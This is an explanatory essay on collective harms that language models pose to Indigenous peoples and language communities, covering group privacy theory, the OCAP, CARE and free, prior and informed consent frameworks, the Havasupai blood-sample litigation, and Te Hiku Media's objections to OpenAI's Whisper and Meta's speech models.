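# Measuring and Governing Collective Harms from Language Models to Communities and Cultures

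## What a collective harm is and where individual rights stop

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, most of it copied from the web by automated programs called crawlers, and often add books and transcripts of speech. During training, the program predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and a procedure compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to make later predictions slightly better. Further training with example answers and human ratings teaches the model to respond to questions. People then use it through chatbots, search engines, translation tools and other products. Most of what training leaves behind is spread across the parameters rather than stored as separate documents, although *LLM Harms*,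 a literature survey by Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), reports that models routinely memorise sensitive fragments. Developers have no easy and reliable way to remove one contribution from a trained model.

This process doesn't require developers to ask a people's permission. If they seek permission at all, it is usually from publishers and website owners. Only a small fraction of the roughly 7,000 spoken languages are well represented in training data, as Shi and DiFranzo (2026) note in *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models*. A single radio archive can therefore make up a good part of the training data for a small language.

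A collective harm is a setback to an interest that people hold as a group, such as control of a language or a ceremony. It need not appear as a loss to any identifiable member. Courts and regulators have difficulty dealing with such harms because they usually act only after someone claims an injury.

### Many small harms, a people's harm and society's harm

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and sorts harms by whose interest is set back. Her running example is a facial recognition system that works badly on people of colour. When the system leads to discrimination against one person, that person suffers an individual harm. When it does this to many people, Smuha calls the sum of what they suffer a collective harm, even if they are strangers to one another. The system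 also causes societal harm by setting back an interest that everyone shares, including people it never scans, in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

Smuha's middle term is easy to misread alongside the literature on Indigenous data, where "collective" usually refers to the group as a whole, not to a sum over its members. From here on, "aggregated harm" means many individual harms added together, and "collective harm" keeps the meaning given above. Either can occur without the other. A translation app that wastes an hour for each of ten thousand speakers does a sizeable aggregated harm, but their people, as a people, may have lost nothing. A company that publishes the words of a restricted ceremony may take no time or money from any member, but the people has still lost the power to decide who hears those words.

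Publishing the ceremony is not a societal harm either, since society at large may be indifferent to it or even enjoy it. But Smuha describes a societal interest as one that goes beyond the sum of individual interests, and a people's interest in its ceremony does the same on a smaller scale. Her scheme, which she built for European law and for goods like democracy and the rule of law, distinguishes harm to strangers with similar complaints from harm to everybody. Indigenous peoples and language communities fall somewhere between the two.

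### Which groups can complain

Some groups are much better placed to object than others. Kammourieh, Baar and colleagues, in a chapter of Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot's *Group Privacy* (2017), start from the self-aware group, whose members identify with it and proclaim its existence. A tribe is the clearest example. It usually has a council or an assembly, and it often has legal personality, so it can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Under some systems of customary law it also makes law. If somebody takes its songs, it has a body that can refuse, bargain or go to court.

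A clustered group is a set of people whom an analyst or an algorithm has put together because their data look alike. The same volume gives an example from the 2014–15 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Basic mobile phone records showed only which antenna a handset was closest to. An authority that relied on them could single out everyone in a district or on a commuter line as a possible carrier and confine the sick and the healthy together. People in such a group have no spokesman, and most don't know the group exists. Kammourieh and colleagues conclude that a right of group privacy (the claim that a group can have a privacy interest greater than the sum of its members' rights) protects only groups that can enforce it in court. For other groups, they want different safeguards, including limits on what anyone may do with the data afterwards.

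Much of the culture that appears in language models belongs to neither sort. It comes from loosely bounded communities, such as the speakers of a language that straddles three countries, a diaspora, or the people who keep up a regional style of music. Members know who they are, but the edges of the community are vague and no institution can give or refuse permission for all of it. A developer who wanted to ask permission would not know whom to ask, and one who only wanted to appear to have permission could probably find some association willing to sign. This makes a complaint about missing permission hard even to formulate. A complaint about how a model portrays the community is more promising, since any member can point to the output.

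### Taking, misrepresentation and a spoiled record

Collective harms arise at different stages of a model's life. The first is taking, which happens when someone copies a people's language, stories or traditional knowledge and trains a model on them without the people's permission. (Traditional knowledge is knowledge that a community develops and passes on, often under its own rules about who may know or use it.) The harm is done at that point, even if the model never reproduces the material. In November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig told an Indigenous technology summit that value flows from Māori communities to overseas firms, which then sell Māori knowledge back to Māori (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Her complaint involves the loss of both the decision about whether the knowledge is used and the benefit from its use,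 and royalties would make up only for the lost benefit.

Misrepresentation occurs in a model's output. A representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, or left out, rather than from denying its members a good or service. Some models reduce a culture to one theme. Another form of harm is erasure, where the output omits or plays down a group, language, history or view compared with a better alternative. Misrepresentation can occur even if nothing was taken from the group, because a model can learn about a people entirely from outsiders. A people that keeps its own recordings out of training data helps protect them from being taken, but may leave the model with only outsiders' accounts.

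Damage to a shared record comes later still. People post machine-generated text in a small language, errors included, on websites and encyclopaedia pages. Learners copy it, and developers train the next model on it. All speakers of the language rely on its written record, but none of them owns it, so none loses property when it fills with nonsense. The closest comparison is pollution, which Smuha also uses to describe societal harm. One instance may be fairly benign, but the damage builds up through repetition, and the people who suffer it often cannot trace it to a culprit.

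### An elder, a plant and a radio archive

Suppose an elder goes on her tribe's radio station and describes how her family prepares a medicinal plant. Anyone who holds this knowledge is bound by her people's rules about who may gather the plant, in which season, and who may be taught. The station later puts its old programmes online so that young people who have moved away can listen. A crawler copies the archive, speech recognition software turns it into text, and a developer trains a model on the text. The model can now describe the preparation to anyone who asks, including a supplement company, and may leave out the elder's warning about the dose. The tribal council objects to this, though the elder herself may not.

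The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) describes one such archive at Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster. It has more than 30 years of recordings and around 1,000 hours of people speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language. Te Hiku built its own speech tools from material that people contributed with full consent, so the example is a parallel for the archive but not for the scraping. In the same article, Kevin Shedlock, a Māori computer scientist, calls individual ownership of data "a very Pākehā" idea (Pākehā are New Zealanders of European descent). Shedlock considers information about an iwi, a Māori tribe or nation, to be collective because many people hold it at any one time.

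The council's lawyer would probably try four things. The elder's consent, if she gave it, covers only her own contribution, because no individual member can consent on behalf of a people, according to the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018). The elder would normally have to make a deletion request under data protection law herself, and it would remove data about her but not the preparation of the plant, which is not data about any person. Copyright covers the recording and the particular words, but anyone may restate the knowledge in other words. Discrimination law protects individuals from being treated worse because of their group, but the model gives everybody the same answer.

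If the tribe owns the station, it may own copyright in the recordings and could sue over the copying. If the elder objects, she may get the programme taken down. But the tribe would win only as a broadcaster, and the elder only as a speaker, so a tribe without either claim gets nothing for the same loss.

Smuha names three obstacles that would hinder even individual claims. The "knowledge gap" is that people outside the company can seldom tell, or prove, what a system did with their data. The "threshold problem" is that each person's loss is too small to be worth contesting. The "egocentrism problem" is that someone can waive a protection for a perceived personal gain and so undercut others who would have acted. This third problem is the important one for languages, although an elder who waives a protection is probably being generous rather than egocentric. Smuha cites the legal scholar Salomé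 Viljoen's point that data from one person can be used to target another who gave none. Similarly, a modest number of willing speakers can supply enough data to model a language that belongs to all its speakers, including those who would have refused.

### The case for individual rights alone

A sceptic can argue that only individuals can be harmed, because a people has no nervous system and no life to lead. If it is bad that the plant knowledge got out, it is bad for particular people, such as a healer who loses her standing, a stranger who takes the wrong dose, or grandchildren who inherit a diminished tradition. Once these harms are counted, no separate harm to the group remains. On this view, the problem in the radio case is weak enforcement, and the gap would close without a new kind of right-holder if developers had to disclose their training data, the threshold for damages were lower,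 and people with small, similar claims could sue together.

There is evidence for this view. Smuha herself concedes that individual human rights have sometimes protected the interests of society as a whole. She cites the 2019 *Urgenda* decision, in which the Supreme Court of the Netherlands relied on such rights to uphold an order that the state cut greenhouse gas emissions. But she cautions that courts typically still require proof of individual harm, so this route will not always be available.

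Individualists also have a moral argument, perhaps their best one, which is that a group's leaders can silence its dissenters. If the council controls the plant knowledge, it can silence the elder, who may have gone on air because she thought the young were losing that knowledge. Nathaniel Raymond, who directed a Harvard programme that studied conflict through satellite images, told a contributor to Taylor and colleagues' volume that community consent is "gendered, class-based and ethnic", and so brings its own problems.

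The sceptic is presumably right that a people's control of its knowledge matters for the sake of persons, living or yet to be born. It doesn't follow that each person's share can be separated out and claimed. Suppose a neighbouring state annexes a town and governs it well, leaving every resident's house and income intact. The residents have still lost something together, and a court would be wrong to ask each of them to itemise her portion. Losing control of a ceremony looks much more like this than like losing a wage. Group lawsuits don't solve the problem, because they ordinarily bundle claims that members already have, and if each claim is worth nothing, so is the total. The individualist might reply by giving every member a right to take part in the people's decisions. That could work, but it assumes that there is a people's decision to take part in, which is the point in dispute.

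The individualist has a stronger case when it comes to clustered groups. The people near one phone antenna share no institution or tradition, and in a quarantine each of them stands to lose their own liberty. The worry about dissenters applies to every kind of group. It is a good reason to examine closely who decides for a people and how, but not a reason to deny that peoples have interests.

### OCAP, CARE and free, prior and informed consent

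Indigenous organisations were working on these questions in practice long before language models existed. Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have authority over data about them, their lands, languages and knowledge, wherever the data are held. Scholars and Indigenous representatives from Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States met in Canberra in July 2015 to develop an agenda under that name. The best-known set of rules predates that meeting.

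Those rules arose from a shortage of data. In 1994 the Canadian government decided to exclude First Nations people living on reserve from three major population surveys, according to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *Our History*. The Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations across Canada, responded in 1996 by forming a committee to design its own health survey. In 1998 the committee adopted the principles of ownership, control and access, and soon afterwards added possession, giving the acronym OCAP. This history suggests that data sovereignty is about producing data as well as restricting access to it. The survey's first phase as a solely First Nations project, which began collecting data in 2002, gathered more than 22,600 responses in 238 communities, 80 per cent of its target sample.

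The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *Understanding OCAP®* defines the four terms. Ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of research and information management, from planning onwards. Access means that First Nations can obtain data about themselves wherever the data are held, and can decide who else may obtain them. Possession is physical custody, which the Centre treats as the mechanism by which a community can assert and protect its ownership. In the radio example, the station has possession until it puts the files on an open website. After that, the tribe still has ownership in principle but little means of enforcing it.

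The CARE principles are the international successor. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, trace them to an Indigenous-led workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in 2018, whose participants drew on OCAP among other frameworks. The letters stand for:

- collective benefit, so that Indigenous peoples gain from the use of their data;
- authority to control, which includes setting the protocols for data that other bodies hold;
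- responsibility, meaning respectful relationships and investment in the community's own capacity;
- ethics, under which Indigenous peoples themselves assess harms, benefits and future uses.

The drafters meant CARE to be used alongside the FAIR principles of open science, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A scraped radio archive illustrates what can happen when FAIR is applied without CARE. Carroll and colleagues count oral histories, clan knowledge and knowledge of the environment as Indigenous data, so the elder's broadcast qualifies on several counts. As an example of an archive acting on such concerns, they cite a directive the Smithsonian Institution issued in December 2019. It has a category for sensitive material, which includes material that calls for an appropriate level of knowledge in the viewer. But CARE binds only those who adopt it,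 and a crawler's operator may never have heard of it.

Free, prior and informed consent has a firmer basis, in human rights law. It means that a people agrees without coercion, in advance, with full information and through its own institutions. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, traces the practice to treaty-making between Indigenous peoples and states, and bases the norm on self-determination and freedom from racial discrimination. In 1997, a UN committee on racial discrimination called on states to make no decision directly affecting Indigenous peoples' rights without their informed consent. The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples uses the fuller phrase "free, prior and informed consent" in several articles.

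Each word in "free, prior and informed consent" has a specific meaning. "Free" means without intimidation or manipulation, and through representatives the people choose themselves, with attention to gender and to different sections of the community, which partly addresses Raymond's worry. "Prior" means at the design stage, with enough time for the people to deliberate. "Informed" means told, in a language they understand, about a project's size, purpose, likely harms and reversibility. "Consent" is the aim of a negotiation that continues through the life of a project, and the people can refuse. The Expert Mechanism was mainly concerned with land and resources, but it is also reasonable to demand that anyone training a model disclose how reversible the project is. An honest developer would have to tell the council that it could remove the recording from the website next year but might not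 be able to remove it from the model.

Experts still disagree on whether the consent norm is a right, a principle or a safeguard, according to the United Nations' *Report on the study on implementing free, prior and informed consent* (2023). If consent is a right, the developer who never asked for it has already wronged the tribe. If it is a safeguard, the council must also name the right it protects, such as the tribe's right to its culture, and show that training the model put that right at risk.

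## The Havasupai blood samples and the case for group privacy

Researchers at Arizona State University (ASU) drew blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, to study diabetes, and then used it for other research. In September 2003 the tribe's lawyers wrote that ASU had invaded tribe members' personal privacy and also "the cultural and religious privacy of the Havasupai Tribe". The dispute raised the question of whether a people can have privacy of its own.

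### What the donors agreed to

Much of what follows comes from the Arizona Court of Appeals' 2008 decision in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents*. The case had not gone to trial, so the court took the facts in the light most favourable to the Havasupai. It drew most of them from a report by Stephen Hart, a Phoenix attorney whom the university's governing board had hired to investigate.

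John Martin, an anthropologist at ASU, had studied the Havasupai since 1963. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked him to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin approached Therese Markow, a geneticist who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested in other topics, but did not rule it out. Almost immediately, Markow applied for a grant to study schizophrenia among them, which she later won. The researchers wrote a script for presenting the project and drew up consent forms, and between 1990 and 1992 they took blood from more than 200 people. In exchange, ASU let 15 members attend summer courses for free. According to the *Tilousi opening brief* (2008), which individual members filed in the case, the Havasupai resisted giving blood at first, but many agreed because they had long trusted the ASU researchers.

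The two sides disagree about what that agreement covered. The Havasupai say they consented to diabetes research, but Markow has said she had permission for wider genetic studies, as Amy Harmon reported in the *New York Times*.

Markow reported in November 1991 that members' genes varied too little to support a genetic explanation for their diabetes, and the researchers concluded that the disease was spreading too fast for genes to be the cause. But scientists at ASU, the University of Arizona and elsewhere kept using the samples, producing at least four doctoral dissertations and various papers on subjects including schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migrations from Asia to North America.

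In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a student's defence of one of these dissertations and asked how he had obtained the donors' permission. According to the members' brief, he readily admitted that he hadn't. The court described his answer as "equivocal at best". A few days later Martin, who had already complained to university officials, told the tribal council that ASU might have mishandled the samples. In May the tribe banished ASU's professors and employees from its reservation. (The university's side later argued that the tribe should have known much earlier, because Martin had mentioned research on genes linked to schizophrenia in a letter of 1997.)

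The Havasupai considered the work on schizophrenia and inbreeding stigmatising, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009). They would have refused the migration research because it contradicts their religious belief that they originated in the Grand Canyon. One member said that the researchers had challenged "our identity and our origins with our own blood", a complaint about the tribe as a whole. Many donors also had more personal complaints, saying they now feared going to the clinic or giving blood for a diagnosis.

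### Two lawsuits and a settlement

The tribe sued, and Tilousi and 51 other members sued separately. The tribe asked for $50 million for itself and the donors. The individuals first asked for $45,000 each and later for $10 million in total. A federal court dismissed the tribe's claim for invasion of privacy and its attempt to sue on its members' behalf, but allowed it to argue fraud, negligence, trespass and breach of fiduciary duty. It also dismissed the individuals' claims about informed consent but let their claims for negligence and emotional distress go forward.

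A state judge then dismissed both cases because the claimants' letters had not given facts to support the sums they demanded. The judge objected that the letters did not show which members were worried or what each was worried about. This comes uncomfortably close to asking members to divide a collective loss into individual shares. The Arizona Court of Appeals revived both cases in November 2008, by two votes to one, because such injuries are personal and hard to quantify. But it relied on precedents about individuals, namely government workers whose employer secretly tested them for syphilis and sickle cell anaemia, and a student whose school tested his blood for HIV without permission. The court repeated the tribe's phrase about cultural and religious privacy but never explained what such privacy might consist of.

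The university's board of regents settled in April 2010, citing a wish to "remedy the wrong that was done", as Harmon reported. It paid $700,000 to 41 individual members of the tribe and agreed to return the samples. ASU also promised to help build a health clinic and a high school on the reservation for everybody, including people who had never given blood. Because of the settlement, no trial court had to decide whether researchers can unlawfully invade a tribe's religious understanding of itself.

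### What anonymous samples would have prevented

If the laboratory had removed every name in 1990 and destroyed the key that linked the samples to the donors, an outsider could not have learned that a particular woman carried a gene linked to schizophrenia. This would also have partly answered the tribe's charge that the published papers disclosed members' private genetic data.

Anonymizing the samples would have done little about the other harms. Researchers would still have used the blood for purposes to which the donors say they never agreed. A paper on inbreeding among the Havasupai reflects on every Havasupai, whether or not anyone knows who gave the samples. A study of where the Havasupai came from also identifies the tribe without naming any donors.

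A distinction from the philosopher Anton Vedder, which Asgarinia (2023) uses in *Big Data as Tracking Technology and Problems of the Group*, helps to explain why. Some properties of a group hold for each member. If a doctor has diagnosed everyone in a ward with malaria, each patient has malaria. Other properties, such as an average or a rate, hold for the group but not for each member. "Too little genetic variation" is an extreme example, because it describes how members differ from one another and so cannot apply to one person alone. Hiding the members' identities does not hide a property of this second kind.

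Withholding the tribe's name too would have left a study of its origins with little value, because readers wouldn't have known which people it was about. Specialists might still have guessed the name of such a small and isolated tribe. Anonymizing the samples would also have made it harder to return them to donors who asked, since nobody could tell whose was whose.

### Types of people, and a column of tanks

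Taylor and colleagues see the same gap across data analysis. Existing protections aim to stop others from linking information to an identifiable person. But analysts of large datasets mostly look for types, such as a kind of customer or commuter, and any one person (a "token" of the type) is often incidental to them. A company or government then acts on the type, and its decision affects everyone assigned to that type. So an analyst can conceal every person's identity perfectly and still expose all of them to a risk. The editors ask whether group privacy can move from "their" privacy (the members') to "its" privacy (the group's).

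Floridi, in *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy*, compares a person in a dataset to a tank in a column when the enemy is targeting the whole column. Floridi, one of the volume's editors, considers existing ethics too "atomistic" but thinks it should be fairly easy to broaden, because we already accept that groups can invade someone's privacy and that groups can sue. The point about lawsuits is weak, because a class action adds little to individual claims. Elsewhere Floridi points out that a pile of books can be too heavy for one person to carry even though each book is light. This is a good reply to anyone who denies that groups have properties of their own, but it doesn't show that groups have rights.

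### Mittelstadt's right for ad hoc groups

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt proposes a right even for clustered groups, the least promising candidates. Mittelstadt calls them ad hoc groups and gives the example of dog owners in Wales, aged 38 to 40, who exercise regularly. An insurer might offer them all a better rate. The traits that define such a group belong to its members jointly, and what one member does can change how a company treats the others. If one borrower defaults, a lender's system may raise its risk estimate for everyone who resembles them.

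Mittelstadt concludes that the group has an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities and is made up of the classifications and predictions attached to it. Mittelstadt proposes a right to "inviolate personality", a phrase from Warren and Brandeis's 1890 article on privacy. This right would protect the group's identity from changes the group does not know about or want. A classification can breach it even if the classification is accurate and has not yet harmed anyone.

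In its strongest form, the right would give its holder control over any processing that classifies the group. A moderate version would give oversight by requiring companies to keep people informed about the groups they have been placed in. The weakest would only encourage companies to educate people about profiling. Mittelstadt thinks the right should in practice be weighed against individual privacy and the benefits of research and commerce. For enforcement, Mittelstadt looks to class actions and the doctrine of disparate impact in American law. In a class action, lawyers assemble a group of people who share a grievance, such as all the owners of a car with a faulty safety harness. Under disparate impact, a practice can be illegal if it falls disproportionately on a protected group, whatever the reasons behind it.

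### Shared secrets and inferences

"Group privacy" has so far covered two different things, which the ethicists Michele Loi and Markus Christen separate. They name one after the saying "what happens in Vegas stays in Vegas". A group has this kind of privacy, here called shared-secret privacy, when there are facts about its members that every member knows and no outsider does. In a looser and more common version, the facts need only stay hidden from a particular rival group. In an American football huddle, for example, it doesn't matter if television viewers hear the plan, provided the other team doesn't hear it in time. Loi and Christen find it plausible that a group with a common life can hold a right to such privacy. A football club, for instance, has its own interest in hiding a player's personal troubles from opponents, separate from the player's interest.

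The other kind, inferential privacy, is greater the fewer valid inferences others can draw about a person's sensitive features from the available data. Loi and Christen reject an absolute right to it because smokers with such a right could have forbidden the research that linked smoking to cancer, to the detriment of everyone who might later have started smoking. People also can't help noticing things, such as signs that a friend has lost her job. Loi and Christen accept, for the sake of argument, a limited right to as much inferential privacy as is possible without unreasonable burdens on others. For people grouped by an algorithm, they think this right would belong to individuals.

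The Havasupai lost inferential privacy. The researchers did not leak a secret the tribe had been keeping, because its members did not know what the tests would show either. The elder's plant in the earlier example is closer to a shared secret, but it doesn't quite fit Loi and Christen's definition, which requires that the facts be about members of the group and that every member know them. How to prepare a medicine is not a fact about a member, and the people's rules may keep it from some members. A better definition of a people's secret would be knowledge shared only with those entitled to it under the people's own rules.

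### Whether a group can hold a right without knowing it exists

*Limiting Access to Certain Anonymous Information* (Asgarinia, 2024) tests the proposal against the philosophy of group rights. It starts from the philosopher Joseph Raz's account, in which someone has a right when one of their interests is important enough to put others under a duty. A group might meet this condition in two ways. On the "collective" approach, the members hold the right jointly. On the "corporate" approach, the group holds it as a single entity, as a trade union does when it makes rules about strikes that don't suit every member.

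Raz, who takes the collective approach, thinks a joint right must be to something that no member could be excluded from, even in principle. The interest behind the right must also come from belonging to the group, and on Asgarinia's reading, people can have such an interest only if they know they belong. Raz's example is self-determination. One person's wish to live in a self-governing community cannot oblige anyone else to bring it about, but the combined interests of many members can.

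For the corporate approach, Asgarinia takes two requirements from other theorists. The first, from Denise Réaume, is that the good be one that people can only enjoy together. A cultured society qualifies, but clean air doesn't, because a hermit could enjoy it alone. The second, from Dwight Newman, is that the group have interests that don't reduce to those of its current members. Asgarinia infers that it must remain the same group as people come and go.

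A clustered group does poorly on every criterion. Its members don't know that they belong to it. If the analyst changes one variable, the result is a different set of people, so there is no lasting group that could have an interest. Each member can individually enjoy protection from profiling, just as each person can enjoy clean air. Asgarinia adds that one member can be excluded from the group's privacy, because an attacker might extract information about that member from an encrypted model while the general pattern stayed hidden. This last argument seems weak because, as an anonymous reviewer of the paper objected, the attacker has undermined an individual's privacy, which doesn't show that anyone can be excluded from the group's. But the arguments from awareness and persistence don't depend on it.

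Mittelstadt replies that awareness and agency may not be necessary. It may be enough that the group has moral standing and that others can make an educated guess about what it would want if it could meet. People do something similar for infants. But an infant remains the same individual over time, and its life can go well or badly. A guess about what the Welsh dog owners want as a group is only a guess about what individual owners want. Asgarinia, Loi and Christen have the stronger argument on this point.

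Clustered groups may still deserve protection. In 2023 Asgarinia found that they fit neither approach but recommended giving them a right anyway, on practical grounds. The 2024 paper replaces the right with a duty, derived from the philosopher Robert Goodin's principle that we have special obligations to people who are vulnerable to our choices. In the paper's example, researchers discover that 88 per cent of people with a certain pattern of purchases are gay. The finding may be harmless in one country but dangerous in another, where the government could use it to bar the group from jobs and schools. Analysts should therefore consider the context and restrict access, for instance by encrypting the patterns they find. The group needn't know or do anything to be protected, but the drawback is that the people who made the discovery also decide who counts as vulnerable to it.

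These objections don't apply to the Havasupai, because members know they belong to the tribe, it has a council, and it outlives them. Their case is good support for a privacy right held by a people, but not for one held by a category such as dog owners in Wales.

### Who decides, and for whom

Even the Havasupai did not act as a single group. The council banished ASU, negotiated a joint investigation and demanded $50 million, while 52 members hired their own lawyers and demanded a different amount. The council and the donors had lost different things, so their claims did not necessarily conflict, but a university that wanted to make amends had to deal with both.

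Looser groups would need an institution to act for them. A 2020 draft report in India proposed one, the "data trust", for data that do not identify anyone. According to Joshi, in *Non-Personal Data Regulation*, the report gives little direct attention to how processing affects group privacy. It treats a group's interest in information as a kind of ownership, which the trust would exercise. Ownership is an odd way to describe an interest in what strangers can infer about you. A trust would give somebody the authority to act, but its officers might represent very few people. Mittelstadt concedes a similar risk, that a prohibition meant to protect an ad hoc group may express the views of one especially motivated person.

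Dissenters face more danger where the institution is strong. A Havasupai woman whose brother has schizophrenia might gladly give blood for research on it. If the tribe can veto inferences about itself, the council can stop the study. The corporate approach does not rule this out, because a group's interest may conflict with a member's. Under the collective approach, she shares the right with the other members, but they can presumably still outvote her.

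In *A Theory of Group Privacy*, Puri responds by dividing the right into three parts. The first is each person's interest in the social identity that comes from taking part in groups, and the second is each person's right against algorithmic grouping. Only the third, an organised group's right to privacy in its own name, belongs to a group. Puri's doctoral thesis, *The group right to privacy* (2022), adds a collective interest in "Mutual Privacy", a shared public good. This interest appears to belong to everybody who lives with data analysis, so it may escape Asgarinia's objections to clustered groups. However, it looks more like a societal interest in Smuha's sense than the interest of any particular people.

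The first two parts belong to individuals, so no council can claim them and use them against the woman with the sick brother, but a council could still use the organised group's right against her. A sensible limit would be to let the tribe decide on research done on its land or reported as findings about the Havasupai, while she remains free to join a general study of schizophrenia that doesn't identify her people. Some research would be lost, because some questions are about particular peoples, but the tribe's veto would cover only the studies that can stigmatise it.

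### Whether individual rights or discrimination law would do

The Havasupai case is weaker evidence for group privacy than it first appears, because an individualist can explain it as a simple failure of consent. If ASU had described each new study to the donors and they had refused, the papers that caused offence would not have been written.

Even if all of the 200 or so donors had agreed to the migration study, the rest of the tribe would have faced the same finding. Asgarinia argues more generally that a finding about a group also applies to members whose data the analysts never used and who consented to nothing. Nobody took blood from the rest of the tribe, so under the ordinary rules of consent they have no grounds for complaint.

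If each member had an individual right against inferences about the tribe, a single objector could block any study, even one everyone else wanted. A shared decision makes more sense when the finding will be about all of them. This is probably the best reason to give the right to the tribe itself, and it applies only to groups that can make a decision together.

Discrimination law would help if someone used a finding to treat members worse, for example if an employer read the schizophrenia papers and turned away Havasupai applicants. It would not help with the migration study, since no one lost a job because of it. It could address much more of the harm to clustered groups. Asgarinia's 2023 chapter assumes that a group right to privacy amounts to a right against discrimination. If it is nothing more than that, extending discrimination law would be simpler than inventing a new right-holder.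 But Mittelstadt points out that the law protects classes it has defined in advance, while nobody can list the groups that an algorithm will form next week. Legislators could partly avoid this problem by regulating uses, such as insurance or hiring, instead of adding to the list of classes.

### A language model's generalisations about a named people

Suppose someone asks a chatbot where the Havasupai came from and whether mental illness runs among them. The chatbot answers that their ancestors migrated from Asia and adds a remark about schizophrenia and inbreeding. The answer identifies no donor, and the model could produce it from abstracts and news reports, without any donor's records in its training data.

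Shared-secret privacy doesn't fit this case, because everything in the model's answer comes from what outsiders have published, not from anything the Havasupai keep among themselves. Inferential privacy fits much better, because the complaint is about what strangers can learn about a people from the available data. But it covers only valid inferences. If the high rate of schizophrenia in the answer is made up, the answer is false but doesn't reduce the tribe's inferential privacy, and the right complaint is representational harm. Mittelstadt's right to inviolate personality would cover both true and false statements, but it is too demanding, because even an ordinary encyclopaedia entry about the Havasupai would breach it if written without their agreement.

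Loi and Christen deny a right to inferential privacy only to groups that an algorithm has assembled. They leave the question open for groups whose members already see themselves as a group, such as a named people. The subtraction argument suggests that a people has a limited claim to such privacy. When a model repeats a published theory about the settlement of the Americas, it gives the user little that a search engine wouldn't, and suppressing the theory would be a loss to everyone else. The claim is stronger when a model combines clinic statistics, old dissertations and forum posts into a profile of a people that nobody had written before.

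Encrypting the patterns, as Asgarinia recommends, would not help here, because a chatbot is designed to give patterns to anyone who asks. Its developer would have to restrict particular answers instead. To learn which answers cause harm, the developer would need to ask the Havasupai, who in 1990 could have told a geneticist which studies they did not want.

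## Indigenous speech and knowledge in training data

The American company OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text program, in September 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. According to Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori. Unlike the Havasupai, who knew which university had their blood, Māori cannot check whether their voices were used.

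That is only about 0.2 per cent of the total, but it is a lot of te reo. According to *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024), the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media trained its first speech recogniser on nearly 400 hours that it gathered through a community campaign.

### Te Hiku Media's objections to Whisper

Four people at Te Hiku responded in early 2023 with *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They called a single model that can transcribe many languages "ground-breaking" and wondered why the press, which was busy with image generators and artists' copyright, had so little to say about it. Willison (2023), in *8th February 2023*, picked out their main questions: where the developers got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to make something new from it and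 release that as open source.

Consent to one use of a recording doesn't imply consent to another. A radio station that puts its archive online gives everyone access, but that doesn't mean it agrees to let a company build a product from the recordings. A station that did agree might still not want the company to share the product with everyone.

Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Context that such tools could "absolutely assist" in reviving Indigenous languages. But Jones found it "concerning" that a non-Māori organisation had released one for te reo, and said that developers were scraping data with little regard for bias or intellectual property. Jones thinks Māori should decide whether Apple's Siri speaks their language. OpenAI did not respond to Context's request for comment. Its website said that it worked "with industry leaders and policymakers" to make AI trustworthy,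 a description that omits the people whose languages it had collected.

Te Hiku also experimented with fine-tuning Whisper, which meant continuing the model's training on a smaller set of Māori and New Zealand English recordings that Te Hiku looks after under its own licence. Transcription is usually judged by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a summary of Te Hiku's post, reports that this rate improved significantly but gives no figures. The new transcripts also had punctuation and followed the speakers' words more exactly. Te Hiku nevertheless said it would not use such a model in production.

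Te Hiku refused to fine-tune Whisper even though refusing would not bring back the recordings OpenAI had already taken. Duncan and colleagues write that data sovereignty obliges them to use data collected with proper permission, and a fine-tuned Whisper would still depend on 1,381 hours of recordings collected without it. Te Hiku would also have found it awkward to keep asking where those recordings came from while offering its community a product built on them.

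Te Hiku could refuse because it had its own speech recogniser. The recogniser's word error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent over successive versions, according to *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024). A people without three decades of radio recordings and a team of engineers would face a harder choice, and it would be difficult to blame them for using Whisper.

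### Meta's New Testament recordings

In 2023, Meta published its Massively Multilingual Speech models, which cover more than 1,000 languages. Meta trained them largely on recordings of the New Testament. These recordings are convenient because speech recognisers learn from audio paired with matching text, and for many small languages a Bible reading is the longest such pair that exists.

Two organisations have objected to how Meta obtained recordings of Indigenous speech. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public corporation that supports First Nations languages in British Columbia, and the Endangered Languages Project, an American non-profit, wrote *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* with Aidan Pine of Canada's National Research Council. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku contributed to the document, which was last revised in June 2026. It says that Meta built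 text-to-speech systems for four Indigenous languages in Canada. It alleges that Meta scraped the recordings from a provider called Faith Comes By Hearing, in "apparent violation" of the provider's terms, and released the models without the speakers' knowledge or permission. It also says that Meta's own researchers reported that they had not consulted Indigenous communities or speakers before building and releasing the systems.

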